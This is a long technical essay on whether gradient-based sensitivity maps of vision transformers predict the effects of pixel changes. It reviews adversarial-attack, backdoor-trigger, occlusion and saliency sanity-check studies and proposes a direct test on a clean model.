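Attacks on ordinary classifiers suggest how large a change can be before the gradient no longer predicts its effect well. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) compares two attacks that may change every value in a picture by up to a fixed amount. The first computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The second takes 20 smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. If the gradient stayed constant, recomputing it would gain little or nothing.

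| Largest change, in grey levels | Vision transformer, one step | Vision transformer, 20 steps | ResNet-50, one step | ResNet-50, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.1% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 38.7% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 86.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 86.5% | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 97.5% | 89.4% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of pictures that the models misclassified, including the 9.3% and 7.0% that they got wrong without any attack. For the base-sized vision transformer, an attack using one gradient works almost as well as one using twenty at a tenth of a grey level. At one grey level, the one-gradient attack fails on more than a third of the pictures on which the twenty-gradient attack succeeds.

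These attacks change all 150,528 values, so small changes add up to a large total. Measured as the square root of the summed squares, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by one grey level is a change of about 1.5, and turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.7. By this measure, a stuck pixel is well outside the range in which one gradient describes these models accurately. But a change in one pixel reaches the network in a very different way from a faint pattern over the whole picture, so the comparison only gives a reason to doubt the gradient.

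### A mark at thirteen positions

Deng and Zhou published the most direct test of the patch pattern. They used backdoored models, which are trained on tampered data so that a small visual mark makes them output a chosen label. The mark was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 pictures. Deng and Zhou placed the square at 13 positions along the diagonal of a patch, apparently training a separate model for each, and measured how often the models gave marked pictures the chosen label.

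A square at offset 6 covers pixels 6 to 9 in each direction, which is exactly the middle of a 16 by 16 patch. The other twelve positions form pairs at equal distances from it:

| Distance from the middle position | Offset towards the upper left | Success | Offset towards the lower right | Success | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.51% | | | |
| 1 | 5 | 96.56% | 7 | 97.08% | 96.8% |
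| 2 | 4 | 96.99% | 8 | 97.94% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 96.56% | 9 | 97.14% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 95.80% | 10 | 97.61% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 93.94% | 11 | 96.59% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 93.51% | 12 | 96.32% | 94.9% |

Success tends to fall with distance from the middle (correlation −0.72, or −0.61 without the middle position), which agrees with the centre peak in the sensitivity maps.

The details fit the map less well. Moving the square by one pixel from offset 5 to offset 6 raises the success rate by 3 points, and moving it one further lowers the rate by 2.4 points. Neighbouring squares share 9 of their 16 pixels, so a smooth peak in sensitivity is unlikely to produce such a jump. If Deng and Zhou used the standard 10,000 test pictures, the random error from the choice of pictures is only about 0.2 points, so variation between training runs is the more likely cause. They call the training results "not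 stable" and recommend repeating the experiment. The rates at all offsets other than 0, 1 and 6 lie between 95.8% and 97.9%.

The lower-right position also does better than its partner in all six pairs. A symmetrical centre peak doesn't predict this, and it would happen by chance one time in 64. The paper leaves unclear whether the square was in the first patch of the picture. If it was, offset 0 was also the corner of the whole image, and the low rates there may be due as much to the image border as to the position within the patch. Deng and Zhou write that they compared centre and edge ten times in different patches, and the centre always had the higher success rate. Ten independent results in the same direction would be much stronger evidence than the table, but they give no figures for them.

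Even a well-replicated difference would be weak evidence about clean models, because the success rate depends on how well the model learned to connect the mark with the label during training, as well as on how sensitive it was to those pixels beforehand. In Deng and Zhou's ImageNet experiments with a single-pixel mark, clean models gave the chosen label to 0.10% of marked pictures, which is the rate expected with 1,000 classes if the mark had no effect. Nearly all of the backdoored models' response therefore came from their training on the mark, and that training may also have changed their sensitivity maps.

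Another of their results comes closer to separating sensitivity from training. In one variant, the model was trained only on marks in the corners of patches, but the success rate was still clearly higher for marks near the centre than for marks at the edges. This can't be due to more training at the centre, but it could happen if central pixels influence the patch vector more strongly, as the map suggests. Deng and Zhou don't report the success rate at the edges, so the size of the difference is unknown.

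They also found that vision transformers trained on a white mark often gave the chosen label when the mark was black. On a mid-grey background, white and black marks change the pixels by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the slopes at mid-grey stayed constant over that range, one mark would raise the label's logit and the other would lower it. Both raised it, so these models' response to large changes is far from linear. The logit could even have a slope of zero at mid-grey and still rise steeply on both sides.

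### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every picture. It is a better test than a backdoor in one respect, because the model has never seen the pattern in training. Benz and colleagues computed such patterns for eight models, changing each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels. The patterns fooled the two vision transformers on 93.9% and 84.8% of pictures and the four ResNets on 87.1% to 93.7%.

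Benz and colleagues amplified the patterns to make them visible and saw tiles in those for the vision transformers. They attribute the tiles to the division of the image into patches. The patterns for MLP-Mixer also had tiles. That model cuts the image into patches too, but processes them with fully connected layers instead of self-attention, so self-attention isn't necessary for the tiles.

The tiles are evidence that the direction of the useful change, which the signed map shows, repeats from patch to patch. They provide little evidence about a centre peak. If the slopes held over the whole range, the best pattern would move every value by the full 10 grey levels, up where the average slope is positive and down where it is negative. Values with average slopes of 3 and 0.1 would then change by the same amount, so the pattern would not show the difference in sensitivity.

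A much smaller experiment by Benz and colleagues supports the idea that shared weights cause the repetition. They trained three small networks to tell a vertical black stripe from a horizontal one, using only one picture of each, and then computed adversarial changes to these pictures. For the vision transformer, the changes consisted of square patches. For the convolutional network, which shares its kernels across the image, stripes appeared all over the picture. For the fully connected network, which shares no weights between positions, the changes were mainly a single stripe in the middle, where the stripe had been in training. With only two pictures, the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

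Visible tiles alone don't make a pattern effective. Patterns computed on the ResNets, for which Benz and colleagues report no tiles, fooled the MLP-Mixers on at least 95.3% of pictures. The same patterns fooled the vision transformers on at most 13.5%, not much more than the roughly 10% these models misclassify anyway. Patterns from one vision transformer fooled the other on 32.7% or 42.1% of pictures, depending on which one the patterns came from. The shared patch grid may contribute to this, but the two transformers also have the same design and similar training, which could explain it just as well.

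### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is far from a tiny change. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues set randomly chosen blocks of ImageNet pictures to zero and measured accuracy on what remained. With half of the 16-by-16-pixel blocks set to zero, a small vision transformer still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for a ResNet-50.

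They then varied the size of the blocks. The transformers performed significantly better when the block size was a multiple of the patch size, such as 32 by 32 pixels. In another experiment, they shifted the blocks so that none lined up with the patches. The transformers still did better than the ResNet-50 overall, but the accuracy of ViT-L, the largest model, fell significantly. Naseer and colleagues think this may be because of its size or because it was trained with less data augmentation than most of the other transformers. Accuracy was generally lower when they removed half of the individual pixels at random than when they removed half of the image in blocks.

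The likely reason is the number of patches that lose pixels. An aligned block of 32 by 32 pixels removes four whole patches, while the same block shifted by 8 pixels in each direction damages nine. Removing half of all pixels at random leaves every patch with about 128 of its 256 pixels. Alignment had the opposite effect in the earlier experiment with DeiT-S, where an adversarial square did more harm when it exactly covered one patch. Alignment helps an attacker because it gives control of a whole patch vector, and it helps a model that has lost information because the other patch vectors stay clean.

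The masks made of aligned blocks, shifted blocks and scattered pixels all hide the same share of the image and, on average, the same share of central and edge pixels. The sensitivity map values under the hidden pixels therefore add up to about the same total for each type of mask. A prediction based on this total would be about the same for all three, but the accuracy differs. The differences depend on which pixels change together, and a map with one value per pixel contains no information about that. The average gradient outer product contains some, but only for small changes.

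### A direct test on a clean model

None of these experiments changes single pixels in a clean model's input and compares the measured effects with the model's map. Kim and colleagues suggested in 2021 that an attacker who may change only one pixel should choose one with a high map value, but they didn't test this. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made the comparison either. The closest is *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026), which correlates each image's sensitivity map before an adversarial change with its map afterwards. For the map it proposes, the correlation was almost zero on eye scans and chest X-rays. The study treats this as a sign that the map responds well to changes that matter. But it also suggests that the original map may not predict the effect of such a change well, because the sensitivities may be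 quite different once the change is complete, though an average over many images may be more stable.

The test could go as follows for a vision transformer with 16 by 16 pixel patches:

1. Make a signed, an absolute and a mean-square map from one set of photographs, using the logit of the top class. Add up each pixel's three channel gradients before taking absolute values or squares. Then average each map over all the patches, which leaves 256 values, one for each offset.
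2. Take 1,000 other photographs. In each one, choose a random patch for every offset.
3. Change the pixel there by 2, 8, 32 and 128 grey levels, both up and down and equally in all three channels, and record the change in the logit of the class that was originally on top.
4. For each offset and each size of change, compute the average change, the average absolute change and the average squared change.
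5. Correlate each of these with the matching map over the 256 offsets, separately for every size and direction.

This takes about two million forward passes, or 34 minutes at 1,000 images per second. Step 2 uses other photographs because an unusual picture could otherwise affect the map and the measurements in the same way and raise the correlation.

At two grey levels, the correlations should be close to 1 apart from random error, so this step is a useful check on the program. The interesting result is how the correlations change as the steps get larger. If levelling off affects all offsets alike, it doesn't change the ranking. But suppose one pixel has a slope of 4 and levels off after a change of 0.1, while another has a slope of 2 and levels off after 0.5. The first has the larger effect for changes of less than 0.2, or 51 grey levels, and the second has the larger effect beyond that.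 A rank correlation would show such reversals without penalising the map for overestimating all the effects by a similar factor.

Random error lowers the correlation even if the map is perfect. If the map's reliability, estimated from two independent halves of the photographs, is 0.9 and the reliability of the measured effects is 0.6, the highest correlation one can expect is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. The observed correlation should be compared with this ceiling, not with 1, and with the correlations achieved by simpler predictors, such as the pixel's distance from the centre of the patch or the length of its columns in the patch embedding. If those predict the measured changes equally well, computing thousands of gradients has not improved the prediction.

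Large changes complicate the comparison because pixel values have limits. A pixel at 200 can't rise by 128, the largest step. At that step, each pixel can move in at most one direction, so upward changes come only from dark pixels and downward changes only from bright ones. For a fair comparison, the map for each direction should use only the gradients of pixels that could have made the same move.

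The logit is a better measure than the label, since most single-pixel changes don't change the label. Deng and Zhou cite an earlier attack by Su and colleagues that searched for the most damaging pixel in each picture and changed the label of only 16.04% of ImageNet pictures. Such a search still offers a check that takes less work. If the map predicts large changes, the pixels that the search finds in a vision transformer should lie at high-value offsets more often than expected by chance.

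The same program could also place Deng and Zhou's white square at each of the 13 offsets in a clean model's input images and record how much the logits change. A peak at offset 6 would be a property of the model itself, because it would not have been trained on the square.

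## Why a sensitive pixel need not be an important one

Even a map that correctly predicted the effect of every single-pixel change wouldn't show which pixels a model bases its decisions on. Three claims about a pixel are easy to confuse:

- The output responds to the pixel if changing it changes the output.
- The model relies on the pixel if its actual content affects the decisions, so that giving it the value it has in another picture would change some of them.
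- The pixel carries information if its value helps to predict the correct label, whether or not the model uses it.

A sensitivity map measures only the response.

### A linear model with three pixels

Suppose a classifier sees three pixels, a, b and c, and answers "yes" when

f = 10a + b − 5.5

is positive. Half of the pictures belong to the class "yes". Pixel a lies in a grey border and has the value 0.5 in every picture. Pixel b is 1 in 90% of the "yes" pictures and 10% of the others, and otherwise 0. Pixel c is 1 in every "yes" picture and 0 in every other, but the model gives it no weight.

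| Pixel | Slope | Share of the variation in f between pictures | Decisions that change if the pixel takes its value from a random picture | Best accuracy from this pixel alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0% | none | 50% |
| b | 1 | 100% | half | 90% |
| c | 0 | 0% | none | 100% |

Pixel a scores ten times as high as b in a signed or absolute map and a hundred times as high in a mean-square map. These scores correctly measure how strongly f responds to each pixel. If a camera fault lowered a from 0.5 to 0.4, f would fall by 1 and the model would answer "no" to every picture. But a can't explain why the model says "yes" to one picture and "no" to another.

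The result for pixel a also depends on the test. Replacing its value with one from another picture doesn't change f, but turning it black lowers f by 5, which makes the pixel look essential.

Training can easily leave large weights on constant pixels. If a pixel is black (value 0) in every training picture, the training gradient for its weight in a linear model is always zero. Without a penalty on large weights, the weight keeps its random starting value, and a sensitivity map would display it even though it reflects nothing learned from the data.

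Removing pixels can also make them look less important than they are. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, point out that when several patches contain the same evidence, deleting one may change the output very little. The opposite test, inserting a single patch into a blank image, deprives the patch of its context. Izadi and colleagues instead run a vision transformer on the original image and on a blank one, copy the internal vectors of one patch and its neighbours into the blank run, and measure the class score. They copy only from the first two thirds of the layers, because later layers mix in more of the background.

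On a large vision transformer, the method's maps scored 30.8 (insertion score minus deletion score), compared with 22.8 for the next best method and −5.5 for one based on the gradient times the input. On another large model, DeiT3-L, an existing method did better, scoring 35.8 against 33.3. These scores depend on deleting and inserting pixels, so they have some of the weaknesses the method is meant to avoid.

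### Changing the logits without changing the decisions

Adding the same quantity to every logit, as mentioned earlier, can change a logit map without changing any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how far this can go by adding an arbitrary function of the image, g(x):

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

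∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

The factor e^g cancels in the first line, while ∇g in the second can be anything.

For example, let g be minus the dog logit. Adding g to logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, wolf and cat gives 0, −2 and −3, which produce the same probabilities. The dog logit is now 0 for every picture, so its sensitivity map is black, although the classifier recognises dogs as well as before. g could instead be a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights that form a drawing of a teapot. If the weights are large enough, the teapot appears in the map of every class.

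The argument about shifted logits doesn't apply if we differentiate something that g can't affect, such as a difference between two logits, a probability or the loss.

Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction adds ε sin(mx) to the loss, which changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by εm. The same construction works for logit differences. For stored images with 256 brightness levels, m can be 2π × 255. The added term is then zero at every level, but its slope there is εm, or about 16 for ε = 0.01. Two models could therefore give identical outputs for every image file and still have very different gradients.

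This second construction is less worrying in practice. It needs an output that rises and falls within one grey level, which ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce. It is also easy to detect, because a slope of 16 predicts a change of 0.06 for one grey level, but the actual change is zero. A shared g, by contrast, can be smooth and large, and the cross-entropy loss does not penalize it. Logit differences are therefore a clear improvement over single logits, though the map then depends on which classes are compared.

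Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of real networks highlight objects because training happens to make each logit behave like the logarithm of a probability density for images of its class. The gradient would then point towards more typical images of that class. To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with a term that improves the match with such a density, another with a term that worsens it, and a third with a penalty on large gradients.

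They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the picture's mean value and measured accuracy. The gradients of the improved and penalised models were best at finding pixels the model did not need, and those of the worsened model were worst. The first two sets of gradients were also better than the ordinary ResNet's gradients at finding pixels it did not need.

It is strange for one model's gradients to explain a second model better than the second model's own gradients do. A likely reason is that the first model's gradients show where the typical content of a class is, which is useful for any reasonable classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring such tests by probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit can come from g alone.

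### Maps that survive randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose, as a minimum requirement, that saliency maps should change when the model's weights change. They replace the trained weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after. They do this in all layers at once, in one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the last layer towards the first. In a second test, they train the model on shuffled labels. They compare the maps by the rank order of the pixels and by two measures of visual similarity.

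Plain gradients should easily pass tests of whether a map depends on the model's weights and training labels, since in a linear model the gradients are the weights. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed include guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each layer, and Guided Grad-CAM. Their maps barely depended on either. Such maps can still look convincing, because even a simple edge detector outlines the object neatly without using the classifier.

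Later work complicated these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to new weights. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there. But Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, list integrated gradients among the methods that fail.

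The disagreement may come from how signs are treated. Integrated gradients multiply a gradient by the input's difference from a baseline. The baseline is often black, in which case black pixels get a value near zero whatever the weights are. With random weights, the signed values may have no correlation with the original ones, even though their absolute values still trace the bright parts of the picture.

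*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the pictures. When a picture contains only one object, a map that outlines it can look much the same for a trained and a random model. The paper's tests used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate model to recognise each. The maps then highlighted the object that each model had to recognise and looked different from those of a random model. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, so according to the paper these tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

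Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a low correlation between its maps before and after the weights were randomised, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A logit map with the teapot added would also pass, because randomising the weights would destroy the teapot.

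Randomising a model's weights helps show which patterns in its sensitivity map come from the architecture and which the model has learned. Some of a ResNet's checkerboard should remain, because the kernels still overlap unevenly, but a vision transformer's centre peak should disappear. A pattern that remains after randomisation is therefore not a failure of the sensitivity map.

### Responding to places where the object could have been

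Shah and colleagues tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information than pixels with small ones. They ranked the pixels in each picture by gradient size, kept the top k percent and set the rest to zero. They then trained a new network on these reduced pictures and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the bottom k percent and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. The difference should be positive if larger gradients mark more useful pixels.

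| Dataset | Ordinary network | Accuracy with top pixels minus accuracy with bottom pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | fully connected | positive for all k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | fully connected | no better than a random ranking for most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40% |

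Each result is an average of five runs. For the two ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Networks trained on adversarial examples did much better. On SVHN with k = 10%, their difference was roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary network's.

The experiment doesn't directly show what the original network relied on, because it measures the accuracy of a new network. The pattern of zeros also depends on the original network's gradients, so the new network may learn something about the label from which pixels are missing. This can affect the top and bottom versions differently.

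A second experiment avoids this problem because the useful pixels are known in advance. In the BlockMNIST dataset, each picture has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless square in every picture. The order of the blocks is random. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

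"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" (Shah et al., 2021) uses the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient for one picture also highlights places where other pictures have their useful features. Suppose each input has ten values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. The model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ is always right, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, even when only x₃ is nonzero.

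A linear model has the same gradient for every input, but a network with a hidden layer need not. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can still happen in such a network. In the limit of an infinitely wide hidden layer, training leads to a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes, provided it converges. For a noisy version of this data, they show that one such classifier has equally large gradients in every block where the signal can appear and zero gradients elsewhere. The gradients of a trained network with 10,000 hidden units also gave all five positions equal weight. When the same type of network was trained on adversarial examples, its gradients highlighted only the position with the signal.

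The slope at x₁ is correct, since the output would rise if x₁ did, but it is a poor explanation of a picture in which x₁ is 0. Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives 1 or −1 at x₃ and 0 everywhere else, which is the right explanation in this example. Leakage matters much less for a sensitivity map, because the map is supposed to show every position that the model responds to.

### Splitting a transformer's gradient

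Wróbel and colleagues separate a transformer's response to a change from the way it computes its current output. They write each layer as an operation L(X) that depends on the input X and acts on it, plus a constant B:

F(X) = L(X)X + B

For a small change D, the product rule gives

change in F ≈ L(X)D + (change in L)X

The first term is the current transformation applied to the change, and the second comes from the change in the transformation itself. In self-attention, L contains the attention weights, so the second term shows the effect of redistributing attention. The second term is zero for a linear layer, such as the patch embedding.

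The two terms can have opposite signs. The Swish function, which some networks use instead of a ReLU, multiplies x by s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = −2, the current transformation multiplies the input by s = 0.12. But s also rises with x, which adds −0.21 to the slope and brings it to −0.09. Raising the input slightly therefore lowers the output, even though the input's weight is positive.

Wróbel and colleagues keep only the first term by blocking the gradient through the attention weights, normalisation statistics and similar factors. They then average over 50 randomly shifted, rotated, flipped and noisy copies of the picture, undoing the movement each time, and multiply the result by the input.

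The DAVE method was tested on four-picture grids like those used for the B-cos models. A map spread evenly over the grid would put 25% of its total on the correct picture.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Best other method | 58.4% | 55.5% | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

DAVE also kept the class probability most stable when pixels were removed in order from the lowest map values to the highest. But the DAVE paper gives scores only for the complete method and shows the separate steps as pictures. The improvement may come mostly from the averaging, in which case it would be little evidence for the value of dropping the second term. The paper doesn't report a test with randomised weights. DAVE explains a single logit, so adding g to every logit can change its maps too.

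The first term alone would be a poor guide to the effect of changing pixels. Gu and colleagues found that adversarial patches attracted attention, and the second term contains this kind of effect.

### Methods that work on one architecture and fail on another

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows how much the quality of saliency maps depends on the model. They ranked the methods on each of the eight models by how often a saliency map's highest value fell inside a box around the object. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35 between models. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention, was 0.17.

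Plain gradients did worse on several transformers. Their highest value fell inside the box around the object for 82% of pictures with ResNet-50, 65% with ViT-B/16 and 62% with Swin. A random point would fall inside about 61% of the time, because the boxes are large. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the map's total within the object's exact outline. That share was 44% for plain gradients on ResNet-50 and 30% on ViT-B/16, compared with 18% for a random map.

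Grad-CAM also looks weaker on the stricter measure. On Swin, its highest value was inside the box for every picture, but only 51% of its total was inside the outline. Its enlarged 7 by 7 grid forms a coarse blob that easily covers a large object in the middle, but it can't distinguish which pixels within each block matter.

Comparing a map with object outlines tests whether the map highlights the object, not whether the model relies on the object. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map would score badly. The benchmark therefore also measured how well map values correlated with changes in the output when parts of the pictures were hidden. The average correlations for the different methods and models were between −0.07 and 0.09, and no method was consistently best across models. Nishankar and colleagues describe these results as noise because the correlations for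 single pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.23. But with 1,000 pictures, the random error of an average is only about 0.007, so some of the average correlations are probably real, though very weak.

The models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences in size could explain part of the variation between architectures.

### Whether to remove the fixed grid from a saliency map

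The grid in an input gradient is part of the model's response, unlike the blocks in a Grad-CAM map. Wróbel and colleagues remove the grid, which makes sense if the map is meant to show what distinguishes one picture from others, but makes the map wrong if it is meant to predict the effect of small changes.

Suppose a model is usually 30% more sensitive at the centre of a patch than at the edge. In one picture, a central pixel has a gradient of 2.6 and an edge pixel has one of 2.4. Dividing the central gradient by 1.3 and the edge gradient by 1, to correct for the usual difference, gives 2.0 and 2.4, so the order reverses. The central pixel has the larger effect, but the edge pixel's gradient is more unusual for its position.

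A strong grid may also matter less for photographs than it seems to. Suppose one model computes 2x₁ from two neighbouring pixels and another computes x₁ + x₂. Their maps are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so only the first has a grid. But if the two pixels have the same variance and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between the two outputs has only 2.6% of the variance of x₁ + x₂. The models therefore give almost the same outputs on photographs, although only the second responds when someone changes x₂ alone. This fits Kim and colleagues' suggestion that a network can do without some of its input when it only needs the overall content of a picture.

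Dividing by the usual grid pattern is a simple way to remove the grid. The pattern should be averaged over all patches of other pictures, since otherwise the division would also remove the effect of central objects. The division is only approximate in a vision transformer, because the pattern inside a patch also depends on the picture. Filtering out high frequencies removes real detail along with the grid. Averaging the maps from shifted copies of the picture is more selective, because once the shifts are undone, the content lines up but the grid falls in a different place each time. Wróbel and colleagues shift by up to a tenth of the image, or about 22 pixels, which is more than the width of a patch.

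### Groups of images with opposite patterns

Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling, but averaging can still hide differences between groups of pictures. Suppose the average absolute gradient is 3 in the upper part and 1 in the lower part for half of the pictures, and the reverse for the rest. The absolute map shows 2 everywhere, although no picture has an even pattern.

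On BlockMNIST, the input gradients of ordinary networks highlight both blocks in every picture, while those of networks trained on adversarial examples highlight only the block with the digit, which is on top half of the time. Sensitivity maps averaged over the dataset should have about equal totals in the upper and lower halves for both kinds of network, so they would not show this obvious difference.

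A small group is even easier to miss. If only 5% of the pictures have the reversed pattern, the averages are 2.9 and 1.1, and the map looks like a slightly weaker version of the majority's. Comparing maps from two random halves of the pictures doesn't reveal the group, because both halves contain the same mixture, so the maps agree.

Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their benchmark, which averages over 1,000 pictures without separating the classes. Failures that mainly affect small or textureless objects would not show up in the average. No study seems to have looked for hidden groups in sensitivity maps.

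The simplest check is to make separate maps for known groups, such as classes, indoor and outdoor scenes, or pictures from different cameras. For unknown groups, one can average each picture's absolute gradient within each patch, divide the 196 values by their sum, and cluster the results. Any clusters should then reappear in a new set of pictures. A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 pictures has only 50 members, enough to show a difference between the upper and lower parts of the image but not between the cells of a fine grid.
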